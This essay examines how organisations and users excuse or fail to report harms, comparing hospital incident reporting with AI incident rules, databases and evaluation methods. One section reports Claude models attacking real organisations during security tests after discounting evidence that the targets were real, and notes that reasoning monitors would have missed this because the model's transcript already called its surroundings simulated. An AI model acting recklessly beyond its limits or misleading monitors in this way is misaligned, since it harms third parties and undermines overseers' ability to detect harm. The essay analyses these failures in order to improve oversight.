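| Nobody had made a visible error | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| It wasn't on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |

The fifth reason is close to what Vaughan described. Staff had reported every fall among the sampled events, but only 1 of the 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Hospitals often focus their safety work on falls, whereas catheter infections are a common cause of harm that staff may have come to expect. Severity made little difference to reporting. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that had killed or permanently disabled a patient, and in the later study, too, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than those that caused temporary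 harm.

Still, none of this proves rationalization, which requires a change of standards. A nurse who learned in training that a certain side effect is normal, and has thought so ever since, hasn't changed any standard. The nurse may also be right that nobody did anything wrong. In an earlier report on the same patients, the inspector general judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events. The inspector general counted harm from medical care whether or not it was preventable, so a nurse who takes "harm" to mean "harm from a mistake" is using a narrower definition.

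Hospital policy also explains some of the gap. Graban notes that some hospitals tracked only serious injuries, deaths or events on an official list. Staff who followed such a policy and left an event unreported might privately have thought it had harmed the patient.

The explanations also came late or secondhand. Hospitals answered the later survey in 2023, about five years after the events, and administrators in the 2012 study were suggesting what other people had probably thought. A hospital that had failed to record an infection might prefer to call it a "known complication". To test for rationalization, researchers could ask staff to classify written cases from another hospital, mixed with disguised cases from their own. If staff called an infection "harm" elsewhere but "a complication" on their own ward, a narrow definition alone would not explain the difference.

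Hospitals often did little even with the harms they captured. The inspector general had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to know what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 led to improvements. Hospitals often gave the same reasons for not investigating an event as for not recording one, such as that the harm was a known risk of the treatment.

Hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 events to the federal Medicare agency or to their state, but they reported only 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. In another case, a hospital didn't report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's doctors found it had developed more than three days after admission. The staff may have sincerely held a belief that also suited the hospital, and the hospital's own report would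 not have revealed the mistake.

### Who decides that an AI incident counts

The rules on AI incidents, like those for hospitals, leave the first decision to the organisation with the most to lose. The main duties as of December 2026 are these:

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | December 2027 for many systems, August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
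| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Article 73 follows the four steps almost exactly. A provider has to report a "serious incident" once it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so it can't wait until it is certain. The law also covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and so leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But the provider still makes the first judgement on whether a link is likely, so an institution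 as sure of its software as the Post Office was would have found nothing to report.

If the clinics' letter-writing system counted as high-risk, reporting a harm would depend on two judgements. The clinics would have to recognise a serious incident and tell the system's provider, and the provider would then have to agree that its system was probably involved. The high-risk rules have been delayed, so even this reporting duty will not apply to most such systems for at least another year.

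California's law covers much rarer events. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

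A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds exclude nearly all harm to ordinary users, so a company can leave out Alan's $3,000 loss without having to excuse it.

The Californian law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders can therefore dispute a developer's classification, though they will seldom know that this kind of incident has happened. Employees are more likely to know, and the law protects some of those who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

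### A developer that judged its own system more harshly

Organisations don't always move towards kinder explanations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

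In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation after its researchers examined the models' written reasoning more closely and reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company now judged the conduct misaligned, meaning that the models' behaviour was partly at fault, along with the way people had set up the test. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

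Anthropic changed its attribution to one that reflected worse on its product. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that organisations only learn to excuse their systems, though it is less certain how typical the case is. Anthropic had already made the incidents public and signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to the transcripts for an independent investigation. A company that expects outsiders to read the same evidence has a reason to be strict with itself. Anthropic also chose which methods to use and how severe to call the result, and it maintained that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment.

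Outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find a fourth incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff found this set, which included the fourth incident, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The assessment suggests that excuses can mislead automated monitors too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was happening. The monitors had no stake in the outcome, but they misclassified the harm because the record they were reading already contained an excuse.

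### What public databases collect

Public databases can include harms that no law covers, but only if someone has noticed and described them. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, including 279 in roughly the first nine months of 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Hoffmann notes that the database relies on journalism, so it contains too many dramatic or topical cases and probably too few mundane ones, in which a working system causes harm in a particular setting. For example, journalists are more likely to report a forged video of a celebrity than a clinic letter with a missing line.

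The numbers therefore don't reliably show whether AI is becoming more harmful. Some hospital administrators in the 2012 study couldn't tell whether a rise in reports in their own systems meant more harm or better reporting. A fall is just as ambiguous, as the two years at the clinics show.

A database can also preserve an organisation's first explanation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. Its entry on the Claude incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates from 1 September, before Anthropic's reassessment. The entry has an AI-generated summary and attributes the break-ins to a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments". A researcher who used it to count the causes of AI incidents would record a faulty set-up rather than a misaligned model.

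Some harms don't fit into a database. To study how AI causes harm, Hoffmann's team looks for a chain of events that directly links what a system did to what somebody suffered, which is a sensible way to exclude coincidences. But Hoffmann points out that the effects of relying on AI in education, or of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely take the form of a single incident. Joel lost his Polish over five years, one translated novel at a time, so even if he came to mind the loss very much, he would have no particular event to report.

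## Ways to collect evaluations after a harm

To learn about Joel's lost Polish, a developer would have to ask him or test his reading. If asked, he might judge his reading by standards that had changed along with it. Researchers who study patients and job applicants have faced similar problems, and some of their methods would work for AI.

### Criteria written down in advance

One protection against excuses is to ask people, before they get a result, what would count as a bad one. If Alan had written "losing more than $500 is a failure" before taking the advice, he could still decide later that the bond was a poor product, but the developer could compare his rating with what he wrote. This guards mainly against rationalization and against people changing their minds about what matters.

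The best evidence comes from experiments on hiring. In the three experiments of *Constructed Criteria*, people assigned men and women to stereotypically male or female jobs. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured gender had, rather than seeing different strengths in the men and women. The discrimination disappeared when people committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The participants had no loss to excuse, but those who hadn't committed to criteria first were choosing a standard to fit an answer they already wanted, as Alan seems to be doing.

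People often can't say in advance what they will care about. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine programmers who graded a language model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had planned to fail any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to pass answers that were mostly proper nouns. The paper calls this "criteria drift" and concludes that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs a person has seen. *RubricCraft* (2026) restates this conclusion.

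Adding a criterion for a mistake that nobody had imagined is learning, but relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it looks more like NASA's treatment of the damaged O-rings. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares criteria written before and after people saw a model's outputs, but does not settle how much of the change is learning. A developer could let people revise their criteria, keep the dated original, and score the outcome under both. If Alan's loss gets two stars under his old criteria and four under his new ones, the developer can ask him why he made the changes that raised the score.

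### Ratings repeated over months

Asking the same person several times shows when their view changed. If Ruth had rated the assistant on the day, in the week her friend blocked her, and four months later, the developer might have seen five stars, then one, then four. Those ratings would separate her initial misery from her settled view, but they wouldn't explain why her rating rose again.

The timing of an evaluation can make a large difference to its result. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which people rated their mood before and after each conversation. An AI that sought a relationship with them improved their mood at first, but the improvement shrank with repetition, and after a month the researchers found no discernible effect on emotional or social health. A survey in the first week would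 have overstated the benefit.

Ratings can also drift over time for no obvious reason, so it helps to have people rate an unchanged item again. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate ideas for studies twice, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, which Zhang and colleagues tuned to the first set of ratings before the second round. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds, without the researchers being told it would, and its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. The AI system's ideas also seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared after adjusting for the change in the repeated idea's score. The rise of 0.44 could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the study is better evidence that a control is needed than that the researchers had become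 more lenient.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that it had really changed. That is equivalent to nearly two stars on a scale of one to five, so Alan's imagined shift would be only just large enough to detect. For the average score of all 63 people, a change of about 0.6 points would be enough. Repeated ratings are therefore much better for detecting a shift across a service's users than for identifying which users have shifted.

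### The then-test

Often nobody recorded a rating beforehand, so quality-of-life researchers use a "then-test", which asks people to rate their past state by their present standards. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) gives the example of Bill, a patient who rated his health at 3 out of 10 six months ago and rates it at 5 today, a gain of two points. When his doctor asks how he would now rate his health six months ago, he answers 9, because he hadn't known how bad the symptoms could get, so by his present standards he has lost four points.

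The then-test is meant to correct for recalibration, as in Devi's case. It does little to correct for excuses and may make them harder to see. Suppose Alan rated his finances at 8 before the advice and 6 after it. If he has since decided the bond was a poor product, he may now rate his old finances at 5, and the then-test will show a one-point gain from advice that cost him $3,000. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* lists effort justification and the wish to give a socially acceptable answer among the other possible causes of a changed then-test score.

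The method also relies on memory. Bill thought he had originally said 6, because he had forgotten how anxious he was. McPhail and Haines therefore add a "recall test", which asks patients what they answered the first time, and use the error to adjust the result. Bill's memory was three points too high, so his loss of four becomes a loss of one. In a trial with 101 older hospital patients, the then-test disagreed with the ordinary before-and-after comparison by a clinically meaningful amount for 83.2% of patients before the adjustment and 7.9% after it.

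This seems to show that faulty memory caused most of the disagreement, but the arithmetic allows another explanation:

$$(\text{now} - \text{then}) + (\text{recalled} - \text{original}) = (\text{now} - \text{original}) + (\text{recalled} - \text{then})$$

The left side is the adjusted then-test, and the first bracket on the right is the ordinary comparison. The two agree whenever a patient gives the same answer to the then-test and the recall test. The patients' average answers were close, at 0.215 and 0.231 on a scale where 1 is perfect health. They may have misremembered their health, or not distinguished between two similar questions in the same sitting.

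Interviews suggest that people struggle with such questions. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered. Patients considered the same period as in their first interview and described their condition similarly in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One man, asked about the week before his radiotherapy started, talked about the time before his diagnosis. Patients also used different standards of comparison more often between the two questionnaires they answered on the last day of treatment than between questionnaires several weeks apart.

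There is also no standard correction for errors in memory. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* says that people tend to overrate their past health, whereas McPhail and Haines's patients remembered giving lower scores than they had actually given.

These weaknesses matter because the correction often changes a study's results. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, found 71 then-test studies with enough data to check. The correction changed the statistical significance of at least one result in 59% of them and the size of at least one in 61%. It changed a decision, such as whether a treatment works, in only 8%, though many studies never considered decisions. In one study of 74 knee-replacement patients, the operation counted as cost-effective on one measure only after the correction. An overseer should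 probably use the then-test only when nobody recorded an earlier rating, and shouldn't assume the corrected figure is the true one.

### Informed people who were not affected

Another option is to have people who didn't experience the harm evaluate it from a full account of what happened. Like the simulated judge in hindsight training, they haven't made a choice they might want to defend or suffered a loss they might get used to.

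Relatives know the person well, but they are often affected too. If Alan's wife shared his savings, she also lost the $3,000. In *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, patients' partners sometimes reported a worse quality of life than the patients did, and the partners' standards also shifted over the six months.

Strangers may instead impose their own values, as they might when judging Joel's loss of his Polish. One remedy is to have raters apply the criteria the user wrote in advance. Sharma and colleagues take a similar approach when judging conversations. They treat values as something each person has to discover, and count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. On that view, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has not been disempowered.

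Developers can also measure how strict the outside raters are when no one was harmed. Suppose unharmed users give an average of 4.5 stars and raters give the same cases 4.0. That half-star gap is ordinary disagreement. If harmed users give 4.0 and raters give those cases 2.5, subtracting the half star from the 1.5-star gap leaves 1.0 star that might come from excuses.

This removes only the disagreement that applies equally to both groups. If raters care more about money than users do, they will still be too harsh about financial losses. Sometimes the user has learned something the rater can't know, so a low outside rating is a reason to ask the user more questions and shouldn't automatically replace the user's own rating.

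### What people do, and what happened to them

Recording what people do avoids some problems with rating scales. If a customer returns a television, for example, researchers don't have to interpret what four stars means to that customer. But behaviour still needs a comparison. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of those who had only chatted about their hobbies.

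Choosing an assistant again is weak evidence that it did well. Someone who has excused a harm will willingly go back, and participants who got no feedback in a study by Jones and colleagues kept following an assistant that was always wrong. Offering to undo the harm is a better test. If Alan really prefers ready cash, he should refuse an offer from the provider to restore his bond at no cost. If he accepts, there is reason to doubt his four-star rating. However, the offer itself might change his view, since people seem to judge a choice more critically while they can still reverse it.

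Measured outcomes, such as a bank balance or a reading test, can reveal harm that a person has excused or never noticed. Liang and colleagues could check each purchase against a list of product features, but most decisions in life can't be checked that way. An outcome can also be good by luck, as Ed's was, and a developer may measure the wrong thing. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between people who got personal advice and those who chatted about hobbies, but they measured well-being with self-ratings, which could also shift.

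### Random audits

In a random audit, an overseer selects cases at random and examines them whether or not anyone has complained. This can reveal harms that go unreported for any reason, including because the people affected have accepted them or don't know about them. The reviewers who checked American hospitals' medical records worked in a similar way.

Audits must be large to find rare harms. If a harm occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, a random audit of $n$ conversations will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The most common severe problem that Sharma and colleagues found appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 conversations would have a 47% chance of finding no example, and an audit would need about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An overseer can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from risky topics, such as relationships,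 and then adjusting the totals to correct for the oversampling.

Automated checks can cover far more. Luettgau and colleagues had licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors write grading rules, and trained a small model on their ratings. The model checked every message in the trial and blocked those it classed as harmful. A later manual review of the flagged messages found that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. In testing, the model was 96% accurate at telling clearly safe advice from clearly harmful advice, but only 70% accurate at choosing the right one of five harm levels. It also rated the advice before anyone had acted on it, so it couldn't detect harm from advice that merely looked sensible.

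### Three users of one advice service

Suppose an AI service that recommends energy tariffs tells Omar, Petra and Quinn to switch to one that costs each of them $240 more a year. A year later, all three give the switch four stars for its effect on their finances. Researchers can combine three methods to find out why.

The first way is to ask people to set their rating criteria in advance. When they signed up, all three wrote that saving up to $100 would deserve four stars and losing more than $200 would deserve one star.

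The second is a random audit. The service picks users by chance and, with their permission, compares their bills with what the old tariff would have cost. It also asks what they know about the result:

- Omar knows that he paid $240 extra, and calls it the price of learning to read a bill.
- Petra noticed the extra cost and complained to the supplier, which refunded the $240 and added $50 in compensation.
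- Quinn pays automatically and believes the switch saved a little money.

The third way is to have unaffected raters apply each user's written criteria. One rater learns only what the user knows, and another also sees the audit's findings. Using different raters prevents anyone from repeating their first answer.

| User | User's rating | Result after a year | Rater who knows what the user knows | Rater who knows everything |
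|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 4 | −$240 | 1 | 1 |
| Petra | 4 | +$50 | 4 | 4 |
| Quinn | 4 | −$240 | 4 | 1 |

Omar has a rating shift of three stars. Petra has really recovered her money, and her rating is right. Quinn has no rating shift but lacks the information that would lower the rating. Raters who saw only the bills couldn't have distinguished Omar from Quinn, and raters who saw only what users know couldn't have distinguished Quinn from Petra. Without the written criteria, the raters would have had to guess how much $240 matters to each person.

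The service should still check whether Omar is making excuses by asking him to rate an unrelated case again, asking about his feelings separately, and offering him the old tariff back. It should also count Petra's case as a failure, because the advice she got was as bad as the others' and she recovered only because she complained.

### Cost and privacy

Following people over time is expensive, even for less than a week. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for an intake survey and five daily sessions, each about 26 minutes long, plus a $4 bonus. That comes to about $56 a person, or roughly $55,000 for the 992 participants.

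People also refuse to take part or drop out. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders for each session and excluded anyone who missed a session. In a study of harm, that rule could exclude the angriest users. When Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues approached 38 cancer patients, 12 declined because interviews before and after radiotherapy seemed too great a burden. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants to the follow-up, but most of those people were not in a crisis.

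Privacy limits what an overseer can learn, even from willing users. It restricted Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. Linking conversations to bank records or later messages would reveal more but would also expose people who never agreed to take part, such as Ruth's friend or Kate's former partner.

The energy service has an easier task because its users' bills contain most of the information it needs. It could ask for permission when people sign up, before anyone has a loss to excuse, and then follow a few dozen users chosen at random. Some people would refuse, so the service would have to compare their early ratings with those of people who agreed, to check whether the users it can follow are more easily satisfied.
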